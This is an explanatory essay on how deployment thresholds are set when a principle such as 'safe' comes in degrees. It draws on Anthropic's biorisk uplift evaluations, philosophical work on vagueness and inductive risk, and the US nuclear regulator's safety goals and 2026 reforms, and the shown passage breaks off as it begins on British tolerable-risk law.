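# Who Sets the Deployment Threshold When a Principle Admits Degrees

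## Why does a principle that comes in degrees need a cut-off?

A deployment threshold is the point on a scale at which deployment becomes permitted or forbidden. Safety regulators, drug agencies, weapons reviewers, AI companies and governments use such thresholds because they must often make yes-or-no decisions using principles that come in degrees. A drug can be more or less effective, for example, but a pharmacist is either allowed to sell it or not. These bodies differ in who holds the authority to set a threshold, what evidence they require and how they revise a threshold once it is in use.

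In May 2025 the AI company Anthropic faced a decision of this kind over a new model, Claude Opus 4. It tested how much the model would help an attacker plan to acquire a biological weapon, and published the results in the model's system card, the technical report that accompanies a release. Groups of 8 to 10 people had up to two days to write an acquisition plan. One group had only basic internet resources, and another also had the model with its safeguards removed. The consulting firm Deloitte graded the plans. The group without the model averaged 25% and the group with it averaged 63%, which Anthropic reported as an "uplift" of 2.53 times. The company's threat analysts had concluded that an uplift of 2.8 or less would keep the risk acceptable, and that 5 or more would add significant risk.

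The score was under the limit, but Anthropic judged it too close to rule out the need for the stricter safeguards it calls AI Safety Level 3 (ASL-3). A related model, Claude Sonnet 4, scored 1.70 in the same trial, and Anthropic concluded that Sonnet 4 did not need them.

"Safe" is a graded principle, meaning a requirement that a system can meet to a greater or lesser degree. A reviewer who calls a system "somewhat safe" has described it but hasn't said whether to release it. Two reviewers can agree on every fact about the system and still vote differently, because one wants "very safe" and the other will accept "fairly safe". If a committee doesn't write down a cut-off, it will still approve some systems and refuse others, and applicants will have to infer the cut-off from those decisions.

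### Borderline cases

Philosophers call this difficulty vagueness. A vague word has borderline cases, and the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Vagueness* uses the word "child" to illustrate the problem. A one-day-old human being is a child, and anyone who is a child today will still be one tomorrow. After 36,500 repetitions of that step, a hundred-year-old is a child. The same argument applies to uplift. If 1.00 is acceptable, and an extra hundredth never makes an acceptable risk unacceptable, then 10.00 is acceptable too. The conclusion is absurd, so the argument must be wrong somewhere, but nobody can name the step at which it fails.

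Philosophers disagree about why we cannot find an exact boundary for a vague word. Epistemicists hold that the boundary exists but that we cannot know where it is. Supervaluationists hold that a statement about a borderline case is neither true nor false. They accept the sentence "there is a cut-off" only because it is true on every reasonable way of making the word precise, and they deny that any one of these ways is the correct one. The two theories have much the same consequence for someone making a release decision, since further study will not reveal the number under either one. Varzi (2003) observes in *Vagueness* that neither the concept of baldness nor our habits of speech specify an exact number of hairs. An authority that needs a number therefore has to stipulate one.

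Some cut-offs are better than others. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy lists simplicity, fruitfulness and fit with existing usage as the grounds for judging a sharpened definition. A line through the borderline region usually fits existing usage better than a line through the clear cases. For example, an uplift limit of 50 would allow models that nearly everyone regards as dangerous. The choice is freer within the borderline region, and it depends partly on value judgments about which mistakes are worse.

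The encyclopedia also distinguishes two sorts of doubt that are easy to confuse in a review meeting. Some cases are borderline only relative to a method of inquiry, so a better method would settle them. Others are borderline absolutely, and no inquiry would settle them. Whether the true uplift from Opus 4 was 2.5 or 3 is a doubt of the first sort, and a larger trial would reduce it. Whether acceptable risk ends at 2.8 or at 2.6 looks much more like the second sort, which adding participants to the trial will not resolve.

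One natural response is to add a middle category. Anthropic did this for a test in which a model works through a long virology task. A score below 50% ruled out the need for ASL-3, a score above 80% ruled it in, and anything between called for more evaluation. This is a sensible way to direct effort, but it replaces one cut-off with two, and someone must still decide what to do with a model that scores between them. In February 2025 Anthropic reported that an earlier model, Claude 3.7 Sonnet, had scored 69.7% on the test, which put it in the middle category. The company released the model under its ordinary safeguards based on its evidence as a whole.

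A fixed threshold also helps ensure that similar cases get the same result. The Open Encyclopedia of Cognitive Science's *Vagueness* contrasts two accounts of the word "tall". In the first, everyone uses the same fixed threshold. In the second, the threshold varies along a bell curve centred on 180 cm with a standard deviation of 5 cm, so a man of 175 cm has about a 16% chance of counting as tall, and a man of 185 cm about 84%. If reviewers likewise had their own thresholds for "safe enough", an applicant's result would depend on who reviewed the file.

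### The parts of a threshold

A number such as 2.8 decides nothing alone. A working threshold has seven parts:

- the scale, which is the quantity that the rule concerns (for Opus 4, how many times better people did with the model than without it)
- the measurement, which places a system on that scale (a two-day written exercise and a grading rubric)
- the cut-off value (2.8)
- the evidence standard, which is how strong the proof must be that the system is on the right side of the cut-off
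- the default, which applies when evidence is missing or inconclusive
- the exceptions, for cases that the rule leaves out or treats differently
- the procedure for revision, which fixes who may change the other parts, when, and with what effect on applications already under way.

A threshold can be defined in terms of one thing and tested by measuring another. Anthropic's analysts derived the 2.8 limit by considering real-world uplift, where an attacker also needs materials, persistence and hands-on skill. The company then applied the figure to a written exercise, which it called a substantially weaker proxy, saying it did so to be conservative. Ho and Berg raise the general question in their title, *Do the biorisk evaluations of AI labs actually measure the risk of developing bioweapons?*

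A model's measured uplift can also change while the limit stays the same. In February 2025 Anthropic reported an uplift of about 2.1 for Claude 3.7 Sonnet, against the same limit of 2.8. Three months later it scored the same model at 1.53 under an updated Deloitte rubric. If the older rubric had raised Opus 4's score in the same proportion, Opus 4 would have scored near 3.5, over the limit, though the published figures do not establish that it would have. Small samples matter too. If the unaided group had averaged 22% instead of 25%, the uplift from Opus 4 would have been about 2.9, also over the limit.

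People who certify measuring instruments have long faced this problem. JCGM (2012), measurement guidance from a joint committee of international bodies, distinguishes a tolerance limit, which applies to the true value of a property, from an acceptance limit, which applies to the measured value. An inspector who fears accepting bad items can set the acceptance limit inside the tolerance limit, but will then reject more good ones. Anthropic in effect did the same when it declined to treat 2.53 as safely below 2.8, although it had published no separate acceptance limit from which an outsider could have learned in advance how close was too close.

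An invented example shows how much the other parts of the rule matter. A harbour authority licenses self-steering ferries if their steering fails no more than 2 times per 1,000 crossings. One ferry's steering fails 3 times in 2,000 trial crossings, a rate of 1.5 per 1,000, so the ferry gets its licence. Each row below changes only one part of the rule and keeps the published limit of "2 per 1,000".

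| Part changed | New version | Result for the same ferry |
|---|---|---|
| Scale | The limit is per 1,000 hours at sea; a crossing takes half an hour | 3 failures in 1,000 hours: no licence |
| Measurement | Inspectors also count the 2 occasions when a crew member took the wheel in time | 2.5 per 1,000: no licence |
| Evidence standard | The trial must give 95% confidence that the true rate is within the limit | The true rate could be as high as about 3.9: no licence |
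| Default | Untested conditions count against the applicant | The trial included no winter crossings: no licence |
| Exceptions | Ferries that carry fuel lorries may not steer themselves | This one carries fuel lorries: no licence |
| Revision | A limit of 1, due in January, binds every vessel not yet in service | Service starts in February: no licence |

The evidence row is strict even with a ferry that beat the limit by a quarter, because a ferry whose true failure rate was exactly 2 per 1,000 would still record 3 or fewer failures in about 43% of such trials by luck. Two countries could therefore publish the same limit but license quite different fleets if they required different levels of evidence.

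### Setter, assessor, approver

Applying a threshold always involves three roles. The setter fixes the threshold, the assessor measures a system against it, and the approver makes the final yes-or-no decision. One body can hold all three roles, as the harbour authority nearly does. With Opus 4, Anthropic set the threshold and made the final decision, but split the work of assessment with Deloitte, which graded the plans.

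*Establishing AI Risk Thresholds*, by Behrens and Özcan, compares AI with nuclear power, food, medicines and aviation. In those older industries, it found, government agencies commonly define the acceptable level of risk, and companies must prove that their products meet it. In nuclear power, the regulator also grants the licence and inspects the plant. Behrens and Özcan found that AI companies mainly govern themselves. A company can still have different people assess a model and approve it, though both work for the company. In April 2026, Anthropic described a process in which its subject experts write up their findings on a model and a designated executive, the Responsible Scaling Officer, makes the final determination.

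The assessor and the approver need watching as well as the setter. An assessor who is free to change the rubric can move a system across the threshold without changing the threshold itself, and an approver who is free to grant exceptions can ignore it.

### Fixing the line early or judging each case

A setter also has to choose how much to settle beforehand. A speed limit of 100 km/h is a rule, while a duty to drive at a reasonable speed is a standard, and drivers learn exactly what the standard requires only when a court applies it. In *Rules Versus Standards*, Kaplow (1992) treats the choice as a question of when the law's content is determined and who bears the burden of determining it. Rules take more work to create because the lawmaker has to study the problem before any case arises. Standards take more work to use, since each person subject to them has to predict what they require and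 each adjudicator has to work out the answer afresh.

The choice between a rule and a standard therefore depends heavily on how often it will be applied. Suppose a rule takes 1,000 days of expert work to write and 10 days to apply to each case, while a standard takes 100 days to write and 100 to apply. Over ten cases, each takes 1,100 days in total. Beyond ten, the rule takes less work, provided that it stays usable that long. By this reckoning, rules suit standard types of aircraft part but may not suit a one-off reactor design.

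Kaplow also separates the choice between rules and standards from the choice between simple and complex laws. Drafters can make a rule as detailed as their resources allow, and a crude standard can also catch harmless cases and miss harmful ones, which is what critics complain that rules do.

The Frontier Model Forum's *Thresholds for Frontier AI Safety Frameworks* (2025) argues for deciding early. The Forum, an association of the large AI developers, warned that without predefined thresholds, decisions about safety measures may become more ad hoc. Its members have found it hard to keep early decisions usable. In April 2026 Anthropic reported that its newest model, Claude Mythos Preview, had reached the top of many of its most objectively scored tests, and that the company's assessments now depended more on judgment. One of its thresholds depended on whether a model could "significantly help"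 certain attackers to make novel weapons. Anthropic conceded that many existing models already met that description if it was read very literally. It interpreted the phrase as a major step-change, of the kind that continuous access to a world-leading expert would bring, judged that Mythos Preview fell short, and said that it would probably rewrite the wording. The threshold worked as a standard, because its content was decided when it was applied. The company that decided the content was also the one the standard was meant to restrain, which Kaplow's comparison of costs does not address.

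### Between yes and no

Most approvers have more than two options. Even in the simple case of inspecting a measured item, JCGM mentions a third, which is to measure again. An approver can also restrict access, release in stages, or approve with conditions. The harbour authority might license its ferry only for daylight crossings with a crew member at the wheel, and lift the restrictions after six months if the failure rate has not risen.

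Anthropic released Opus 4 with the ASL-3 safeguards switched on, without having established that the model needed them. *Activating ASL-3 Protections* explains that company policy allows a release under a higher standard than the evidence clearly requires, and that the company might remove or adjust the protections if it later concluded that the model had not crossed the threshold. The default under doubt was therefore to release with more protection, though for a different developer or hazard it could as easily have been not to release.

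By 2026 Anthropic was giving different users different levels of access. *Behold Mythos!* reported that in June the company offered Claude Mythos 5 to selected partners and sold the public a version with extra safeguards, Claude Fable 5. Anthropic judged that Mythos 5 had not crossed its threshold for novel chemical and biological weapons, but called this "a much less clear judgment than for previous models". In September it did the same with the next version, limiting direct access to Mythos 5.1 to vetted people and organisations.

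These options let an approver match the answer to the degree of risk more closely than a yes or no would. But they also need cut-offs, because somebody has to decide who counts as vetted, how much daylight a daylight crossing needs, and what failure rate ends the six-month trial. A conditional approval also depends on the approver being willing to withdraw it when the condition fails, even though the ferry company will have hired crews and sold tickets by then.

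## Can evidence alone say where the line should be?

More research may not be enough to settle where a deployment threshold should be. In *Facts vs. Fears*, Slovic, Fischhoff and Lichtenstein (1980) doubted that research could settle policy even for hazards with plentiful statistics, such as car accidents. They wrote that facts can inform a policy only up to a point, after which somebody has to use judgment. Since the late 1940s, some philosophers of science have gone further, arguing that even the step from evidence to a conclusion such as "this ferry is safe" depends partly on values.

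### The argument from inductive risk

The best-known version of this argument comes from Rudner (1953), in *The Scientist qua Scientist Makes Value Judgments*. It has five steps:

1. Part of a scientist's job is to accept or reject hypotheses.
2. Evidence never completely verifies a hypothesis.
3. A scientist who accepts a hypothesis must therefore decide that the evidence for it is strong enough.
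4. How strong is "strong enough" depends on how bad, morally, a mistake would be.
5. So scientists make value judgments as part of doing science.

Rudner illustrated step 4 with a drug and a belt buckle. We would want very strong evidence before accepting that a drug contains no lethal amount of a toxic ingredient, because a mistake could kill people. We would accept weaker evidence that a batch of belt buckles has no defects. He also wondered how high a probability the Manhattan Project's scientists had required for the hypothesis that the first atomic bomb would not start an uncontrollable chain reaction, and whether they had ever asked themselves the question in that form.

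Philosophers call the chance of being wrong when accepting or rejecting a hypothesis "inductive risk", a term from Carl Hempel. Douglas (2000), in *Inductive Risk and Values in Science*, showed how it arises when toxicologists test chemicals on animals. They must choose a significance level, which fixes how large a difference between dosed and undosed animals counts as a real effect. A strict level produces fewer false alarms but misses more real harms. False alarms lead to overregulation, which costs industry money, and missed harms lead to underregulation, which damages public health. A larger study would reduce both errors, but a two-year cancer study of 200 rats cost roughly $3 million in the 1990s. For a study of a given size, someone has to choose which error to risk more. Drug agencies make a similar choice when they set error rates for clinical trials.

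Douglas limits the role of values here to deciding which errors to risk. Wanting a chemical to be safe is no reason to believe that it is. Values matter little when an error is very unlikely or would affect nothing outside the research.

### Jeffrey's objection

In *Valuation and Acceptance of Scientific Hypotheses*, Jeffrey (1956) rejected step 1, arguing that scientists should assign probabilities to hypotheses rather than accept or reject them. Suppose a laboratory tests a sample from a batch of polio vaccine and finds no active virus. A doctor wants to give the vaccine to children, and a vet wants to give it to pet monkeys. The evidence may be strong enough for the monkeys but too weak for the children, so a single verdict of "safe" or "unsafe" would be wrong for one of them. Applying the stricter standard to both would make the vet throw away vaccine that was good enough for monkeys.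 If the scientist reports only a probability, the doctor and the vet can each decide whether to use the vaccine.

This model is appealing for deployment decisions because it gives the assessor a purely technical job, but it doesn't remove the value judgment. The doctor still has to decide what probability is high enough for a child, which the laboratory's report doesn't specify. Jeffrey and Rudner agree that someone has to make that judgment, but disagree about whether scientists should make it as scientists.

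Rudner anticipated the objection that an assessor can keep to a purely technical job by only reporting probabilities. He replied that a scientist who reports a probability has accepted the hypothesis that the probability has that value, and so has already judged some evidence strong enough. Jeffrey answered that scientists should not accept such hypotheses either, but he considered Rudner's reply one of the most serious difficulties for his own view. He also conceded that his account looks nothing like ordinary science, since books on electrodynamics list Maxwell's equations as laws without attaching a probability to them.

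Douglas's reply matters more in practice, because it concerns choices that scientists make before they have any probability to report. Her main example is a study of dioxin, a toxic pollutant, that Richard Kociba and other toxicologists at Dow Chemical published in 1978. They gave rats dioxin for two years, then examined slides of their livers for tumours. Other pathologists read the same slides in 1980 for the US Environmental Protection Agency and in 1990 for the paper industry. The three readings gave different numbers of tumours. In 1990 the seven pathologists could not readily agree, so they voted and treated four votes out of seven as a consensus. Maine relaxed its dioxin regulation after the 1990 reading.

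A pathologist who counts every borderline growth as cancer will make dioxin look more dangerous than one who counts none, even if both are equally careful. Hiding the doses from the pathologists can help in some studies, but it could not work fully here because the livers of the heavily dosed rats showed other damage that a pathologist would recognise.

Scientists also had to choose how to extend the results to lower doses. Some assumed that dioxin causes no cancer below a certain dose, while others assumed that the risk shrinks with the dose but never reaches zero. With only 50 female rats at each dose, the study could not have detected a 1% increase in cancer, so its data were compatible with both assumptions. Countries that assumed a harmless dose set acceptable levels about 100 times higher than the United States and other countries that did not.

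An assessor can reduce this problem by reporting a separate estimate for each assumption. That would work for the choice between two dose models, but nobody can do it for every doubtful slide, so the approver will receive a probability that already reflects some of the assessor's decisions about which mistakes to risk.

Philosophers still dispute how much the argument proves. Steele, in *The scientist qua policy advisor makes value judgments*, agrees with critics that Rudner's reasoning is flawed, but argues that scientists who advise policy makers cannot avoid value judgments, partly because of the form in which they have to communicate their results. Hicks, Magnus and Wright (2019), in *Inductive Risk, Science, and Values*, respond to a critic who rejects the argument as applied to risk assessment. They grant that his criticisms defeat some versions of the argument, but maintain that research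 involves trade-offs that no formal method can resolve.

### A formula for the cut-off

Suppose that Jeffrey is right and the assessor can give the approver a trustworthy probability of harm, *p*. The approver still needs a cut-off. Jeffrey used the Bayes criterion, which is to choose the option with the greater expected value. Let deployment bring a benefit *B* if things go well and a loss *L* if they do not, and let refusing count as zero. The expected value of deploying is then

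(1 − *p*) × *B* − *p* × *L*

Deployment is worthwhile if this is greater than zero, which is the same as requiring that

*p* < *B* / (*B* + *L*)

If the benefit and the loss are equally large, the cut-off is 0.5. Jeffrey's example is a skater who thinks the ice is four times as likely to hold as to break. The chance of falling in is 0.2, so if an afternoon's skating is as good as a soaking is bad, it is rational to skate. If the benefit is 1 and the loss is 999, the cut-off falls to 0.001.

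Tests of a system can improve the estimate of *p*, and research can show how many people an accident would injure, but neither shows how heavily to weigh those injuries against the benefits. Two board members of the harbour authority that licenses self-steering ferries might agree that a ferry has a 0.005 chance of a serious collision in its first year. One thinks a collision would be 999 times as bad as a year of good service would be good, so her cut-off is 0.001 and she votes against the licence. The other puts the ratio at 99, which gives a cut-off of 0.01, and votes in favour.

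The cut-off also depends on the alternatives, because *B* and *L* measure how much better or worse deployment is than refusal. If the new ferry were an island's only link to a hospital, its benefit might be 10 instead of 1, and the first board member's cut-off would rise to about 0.01. She would then vote for the licence, even though she still thinks a collision would be just as bad. In *Approaches to Acceptable Risk*, a 1980 report for the US Nuclear Regulatory Commission, Fischhoff, Lichtenstein and colleagues concluded for this reason that no single all-purpose number can express "acceptable risk" for a society.

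So far the formula has treated the benefit and the loss as if they fell on the same people. Suppose instead that the ferry's operator receives most of the benefit, while people living in houseboats along the route would suffer most of the loss.

| Who decides | Their benefit | Their loss | Their cut-off |
|---|---|---|---|
| The operator | 0.9 | 9 | about 1 in 11 |
| The houseboat residents | 0.1 | 990 | about 1 in 9,900 |
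| Someone who adds up both | 1 | 999 | 1 in 1,000 |

All three rows use the same facts about the ferry and the same valuation of a collision, yet the operator's cut-off is about 900 times higher than the residents'. If the law made the operator pay for all the damage, its cut-off would fall to about 1 in 1,100, close to the combined figure, but money cannot compensate someone who has drowned. The combined figure is not neutral either, because the residents could reasonably object to bearing 99% of the loss in return for 10% of the benefit.

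The formula also needs a value for *p*, and Jeffrey noted that many statisticians think we often have no grounds for assigning one. For such cases, the statistician Abraham Wald proposed the minimax criterion, which is to choose the option whose worst result is least bad. The worst result of licensing the ferry is a loss of 999, and the worst result of refusing is a missed benefit of 1, so without trial results a follower of minimax would refuse the licence however unlikely a collision seemed. Jeffrey considered this too pessimistic as a general policy. He granted that such caution is sometimes wise, but said that we lack an account of when. An approver who faces a hazard with no track record therefore has to choose a decision rule as well as a value for the loss, and more data may arrive only after deployment.

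### Can we find the acceptable level by studying people?

A researcher could try to measure the public's values by looking at the risks people already take, a method called revealed preference. The American engineer Chauncey Starr made the best-known attempt in 1969. According to Otway and Cohen's *Revealed Preferences* (1975), he assumed that accident records show consistent patterns in the risks people accept, and that these preferences last long enough to guide later decisions. He then compared the risk of death with the estimated benefit for activities such as mining, driving and flying.

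Starr suggested that the public accepts voluntary risks roughly 1,000 times greater than involuntary ones, and that people seem to use the risk of death from disease as a yardstick for other risks. He also suggested that the acceptable risk grows with the cube of the benefit, so doubling the benefit would justify eight times the risk. A regulator could in principle calculate a threshold from this relationship.

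Otway and Cohen repeated the analysis with Starr's own data and got different answers. For voluntary activities, risk grew with the benefit to the power of 1.8, so doubling the benefit would justify only about 3.5 times the risk. Starr's curve for involuntary activities rested on four points, and one of them, natural hazards, had no measured benefit. Without that point, the power was about six, and doubling the benefit would justify 64 times the risk. The two new curves crossed, so there was no fixed ratio of 1,000 between voluntary and involuntary risks. Otway and Cohen did not trust their own curves much either, because moving a single point could change them greatly. For example, Starr had valued electricity at about $1,000 per person, but another plausible method gave at most about $100.

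Better data would fix some of this, but not the deeper problem that accident records show how large a risk was, while people decide according to how large they think it is, often with poor information. People may also put up with a risk because they cannot avoid it. When researchers in the late 1970s asked 76 members of the League of Women Voters, an American civic organisation, about 30 activities and technologies, the members judged most current risks unacceptably high. If they were right, a threshold based on past behaviour would also allow too much risk.

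Asking people directly in this way is called expressed preference. It can pick up concerns that a death rate leaves out, such as how much a hazard frightens people and how poorly they understand it. Some answers are also stable. When other researchers repeated the survey with a more diverse group almost 40 years later, people ranked the risks in nearly the same order. But a ranking doesn't give the level at which any one risk becomes acceptable.

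The method assumes that people already have a view. Fischhoff and colleagues doubted this for new and complicated hazards, where the values people express may depend heavily on how an interviewer words the question. "A 1 in 1,000 chance of a collision each year" and "one collision every thousand years, on average" describe much the same ferry, but a survey might well find more support for the ferry when it uses the second description. The regulator would then have to decide which result to use.

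In cost-benefit analysis, an analyst estimates the consequences of each option, values them in a common unit, usually money, and recommends the option with the largest net benefit. The *B*/(*B* + *L*) rule is a very simple example. This method makes the trade-offs explicit, so critics can see which figure they disagree with. But it assumes that lives and convenience can be measured in the same unit, and that a gain for the operator can make up for a loss to the residents. When the prices come from studies of wages or from surveys, as they often do, they also have the problems of revealed or expressed preference.

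The analyst also has to decide which options to include. Fischhoff and colleagues thought that in many decisions this choice matters more than anything else. A self-steering ferry may look good compared with no ferry, but much worse compared with an ordinary ferry with a larger crew.

*Risk thresholds for frontier AI* (Koessler, Schuett and Anderljung, 2024) points out that limits on risk usually reflect a concern for total welfare, but can also reflect other principles, such as fairness. Oil and gas facilities in the United States, for example, have to meet stricter limits where the people at risk are in schools, hospitals or prisons. If a death in a school counts the same as a death elsewhere, no calculation of total harm requires the stricter limits. Whoever wrote them had to decide that vulnerable people deserve extra protection.

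### What is left for the experts

An authority could skip all of these methods and let technical experts decide what is safe enough. Fischhoff and colleagues warned that even the best experts may understand a new hazard incompletely, and that professional training can narrow a person's outlook. The houseboat residents might know something nobody had told the engineers, such as that children swim across the ferry's route in summer.

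The engineers are still the right people to estimate the chance of a collision. Anyone who set the limit without their estimates could easily choose one that no ferry can meet, or one that every ferry meets. But knowing how often steering fails doesn't make the engineers better judges than anyone else of how much danger the residents should accept for the operator's benefit. Fischhoff and colleagues concluded that even choosing a method for such decisions is political, because each method favours particular interests and carries a message about "who should rule and what should matter".

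Koessler and colleagues describe the same limit on expertise for AI. Setting a risk threshold for a model means weighing harms against benefits, deciding how much the cost of safety measures should count, and choosing how to treat uncertainty about all of these. They recommend that AI companies start to define such thresholds, but regard regulators as ultimately the most legitimate bodies to do so. Testing a model cannot show whether they are right about regulators, because that claim is about who is entitled to decide.

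## How do safety regulators turn "safe enough" into a number?

Safety regulators usually set a number by comparing a new hazard with a risk that people already live with, such as the chance of dying in an accident or the past crash rate of airliners. They take the existing risk from statistics, but they have to choose what fraction of it the new hazard may add. American nuclear regulators, British industrial regulators and aviation authorities have all worked this way, though their numbers differ considerably in legal force.

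### The American nuclear safety goals

The Atomic Energy Act of 1954 requires nuclear plants to give the public "adequate protection" but does not define the phrase. Congress left the definition to an expert agency, which since the mid-1970s has been the Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC). According to the NRC's *Development of Safety Goals and Implementation of the Safety Goal Policy*, regulators at first did not directly address how safe was safe enough. They made pessimistic assumptions about a few hypothetical accidents and required several layers of protection, an approach called defence in depth.

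Probabilistic risk assessment, a method for estimating a plant's overall risk, dates from 1975. Analysts list the events that could start an accident, estimate the chance that each safety system then fails, multiply the chances along each path to disaster, and add the results.

In March 1979 a reactor at Three Mile Island in Pennsylvania partly melted down. Two months later the Advisory Committee on Reactor Safeguards, a group of independent experts who advise the NRC, recommended numerical safety goals. The committee drafted a first set in 1980. The NRC published its own proposal in 1982, tried out a revised version for two years, and adopted a final policy in August 1986.

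Under the policy, a nuclear plant should add no significant risk to the life and health of individuals or to society's other risks. Two numerical objectives give "significant" a value:

- For an average person within 1 mile of the plant, the risk of prompt death from a reactor accident should be at most 0.1% of the risk of prompt death from all other accidents.
- For people within 10 miles, the risk of dying of cancer because of the plant should be at most 0.1% of the risk of dying of cancer from all other causes.

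Americans' yearly risk of accidental death was about 5 in 10,000, and their risk of death from cancer about 2 in 1,000. The yearly limits are therefore

0.001 × 5/10,000 = 5 × 10⁻⁷, or 1 in 2 million, for prompt death

0.001 × 2/1,000 = 2 × 10⁻⁶, or 1 in 500,000, for cancer.

If 100,000 people lived within 10 miles of a plant that was exactly at the second limit, the plant would cause about one cancer death among them every five years. Other causes would produce about 1,000 in that time.

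The NRC considered 0.1% low enough that people living near a plant would have no special concern, but said a higher risk would not necessarily be significant. Many industry commenters had preferred 1%. The Atomic Industrial Forum, a trade group, proposed limiting an individual's risk of death to 1 in 100,000 a year, 5 to 20 times looser than the two figures above. Chauncey Starr, the engineer who had tried to infer acceptable risk from accident records, suggested an upper bound of 1 in 10,000.

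How strict the objective is also depends on the size of the area. The 1983 trial version averaged cancer risk over everyone within 50 miles. That circle covers 25 times the area of a 10-mile circle, so including many people who would receive little radiation could lower the average. Reducing the distance to 10 miles made the objective stricter without changing the 0.1%.

Neither objective depends on how many people live nearby. A plant beside a village and one beside a city can both pass with the same average risk, although an accident at the city plant would kill far more people. The advisory committee pointed out in 1985 that the cancer objective limited individual risk rather than risk to society.

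### Limits that engineers can check

A neighbour's chance of dying depends on the weather, the speed of an evacuation and much else outside the plant, so NRC staff use two simpler measures. The core damage frequency should be below 1 in 10,000 per reactor-year (one reactor operating for one year). The large early release frequency, which covers accidents that release a lot of radioactive material before people nearby can evacuate, should be below 1 in 100,000 per reactor-year.

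The second figure roughly matches the objective for prompt deaths. If such a release happens once in 100,000 years and kills on average 5% of the people within a mile, a neighbour's yearly risk is 5 × 10⁻⁷, which is the limit.

The 1986 policy suggested an earlier stand-in for the health objectives, a limit of 1 in a million on the chance of a "large release", but did not define the term. NRC staff worked on a definition until 1993, when they concluded that every version would make the limit several orders of magnitude stricter than the health objectives, and the NRC let them stop.

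The objectives apply to the mean of the estimated risk, which gives unlikely but bad possibilities some weight. Suppose analysts think there is a 90% chance that a reactor's true core damage frequency is 1 in 100,000, and a 10% chance that it is 1 in 1,000. The mean is about 1.1 in 10,000, so the reactor would miss the goal of 1 in 10,000, even though its most likely frequency is ten times lower than that.

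A limit per reactor also doesn't cap the national risk, which grows with the number of reactors. If each reactor has a 1 in 10,000 chance of core damage per year, a hundred reactors would together have core damage about once a century, and 400 would have it about once every 25 years. The US government wants to raise nuclear capacity from about 100 gigawatts in 2024 to 400 by 2050. The NRC expects new designs to be safer, and risk estimates for them are at least ten times lower than for operating reactors. But in 1990 it declined to require a core damage frequency of 1 in 100,000 per year for new designs, though it applauded manufacturers who had adopted that target themselves.

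### A goal is not always a legal limit

Behrens and Özcan describe the American core damage figure as one that operators must show they meet. The NRC has given it a weaker status. In its 1986 policy, the Commission said that its safety goals did not replace the regulations and should not be the sole basis for a licensing decision. In 1990 it added that risk estimates were still too uncertain to serve as licensing standards.

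A plant that complies with the NRC's regulations is presumed to give adequate protection. Some of those regulations set hard limits. Morgan Lewis' *NRC Launches Fresh Licensing Framework for New Reactors* (2026) cites one for the accidents that a plant's design must withstand: a person at the edge of the site's exclusion area must receive a radiation dose of no more than 25 rem in two hours. The advisory committee wanted the NRC to use the safety goals to judge whether plants built under the regulations are safe enough as a class.

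The goals still affect individual plants. Travers (2001), the NRC's senior staff official at the time, wrote in *Modified Reactor Safety Goal Policy Statement* that the policy "was not a regulation" but had influenced regulatory actions, above all the guidelines for backfits, which are safety improvements the NRC imposes on existing plants. If a backfit goes beyond adequate protection, the NRC has to show that it would increase safety substantially and that the benefit would justify the cost. Cutting the core damage frequency by 1 in 10,000 or more clearly counts as substantial. When an owner wants to modify a plant whose large early release frequency is above 1 in 100,000, the NRC expects the owner to propose only changes that lower that frequency or leave it unchanged.

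Congress and the NRC therefore set the threshold in this system. The company that wants to build or run a plant makes the first assessment, NRC staff check it, and the advisory committee gives a separate opinion on some applications. The NRC also gives the final approval by granting the licence.

### The 2025 reform order

In May 2025 President Trump ordered the NRC to carry out a "wholesale revision" of its regulations. In the order, published in the Federal Register as *Ordering the Reform of the Nuclear Regulatory Commission* (2025), he accused the NRC of guarding against the most remote risks without proper regard for the cost. The order calls for a decision on any new reactor within 18 months and for "determinate and data-backed thresholds" that focus on "credible, realistic risks". It also directs the NRC to consider the economic and security benefits of nuclear power alongside safety.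 The deadline for final rules was 23 November 2026.

The first big rule to follow, known as Part 53, originated in a 2019 law. Perkins Coie's *NRC Finalizes a New Risk-Informed, Technology-Inclusive Regulatory Framework for Advanced Reactors* dates its announcement to 25 March 2026. K&L Gates' *Navigating Nuclear* (2026) explains that applicants who use Part 53 propose their own risk measures and targets. The Breakthrough Institute's *Part 53* criticizes the rule for not clearly defining "safe enough" and for referring to the 1986 health objectives without making them binding. Applicants therefore help set the threshold, and the NRC decides case by case whether to accept what they propose. That flexibility may suit unusual designs, but it fits poorly with the order's request for determinate thresholds.

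Three rules in the autumn of 2026 dealt with evidence and procedure:

- Newsroom America's *NRC Finalizes Rule to Streamline Licensing Using DOE and DOW Reactor Test Data* (2026) describes a rule that lets applicants rely on results from demonstration reactors run by the Departments of Energy and War. They must still identify differences in design, site or hazards that could affect safety.
- A second rule, which Newsroom America reported on 30 October, shortens contested licensing hearings to about six months in the simplest cases.
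- In November, Newsroom America's *NRC Streamlines Advisory Committee Role to Speed Advanced Nuclear Licensing* (2026) reported a rule that confines the advisory committee to safety-significant issues, including "truly novel or noteworthy" reactor technologies.

Together, the three change how quickly the NRC must examine an application and how much of it the independent experts will see, but none of them alters the 0.1% figure.

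A proposal from the summer of 2026 would make a more substantive change. Nuclear plants, hospitals and other users of radioactive material have to keep people's doses below fixed limits and, beneath those limits, "as low as reasonably achievable" (ALARA). McDermott (2026), in *As Trump boosts nuclear power, regulators seek to eliminate a longstanding radiation safety rule*, reported that the NRC wants to drop ALARA, keep the limits, and require stronger protection as a worker's likely dose approaches them. Ho Nieh, the NRC's chairman, said that this would remove ambiguity without lowering the standard. Pappas (2026), in *How could loosened radiation exposure rules affect public health?*, warned that people near nuclear facilities could receive higher doses than they do now. Both claims can be true, because a plant that can cheaply keep doses to a tenth of the limit might no longer have to,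 even though the limit stays the same.

How much harm that would do depends on how much low doses of radiation raise the risk of cancer, a scientific question much like the one about dioxin. ALARA is based on a model in which every dose adds a risk proportional to its size. Trump's order calls this model unsound, but at low doses it is very hard to tell cancers caused by radiation from the many that have other causes.

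People also dispute who now sets the rules. The Nuclear Threat Initiative, a think tank, found that Trump's orders had "compromised the political independence" of the NRC, partly by requiring it to submit rule changes to the White House for approval (Murphy, 2026, *US nuclear regulator's overhaul of rules to run well into 2027*). Nieh rejected this, saying that "we make and we own our regulatory decisions" and that the NRC would not approve an unsafe reactor to meet a deadline. His reply is more convincing about individual licences than about the rules, since the President chose the direction of the revision and the White House reviews the results.

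### Tolerable risk in Britain

British safety law relies mainly on a duty much like the one the NRC proposes to drop. The Health and Safety at Work etc. Act 1974 requires employers to protect workers and the public "so far as is reasonably practicable". The Health and Safety Executive (HSE), which enforces the Act, treats this as equivalent to reducing risks until they are "as low as reasonably practicable" (ALARP).

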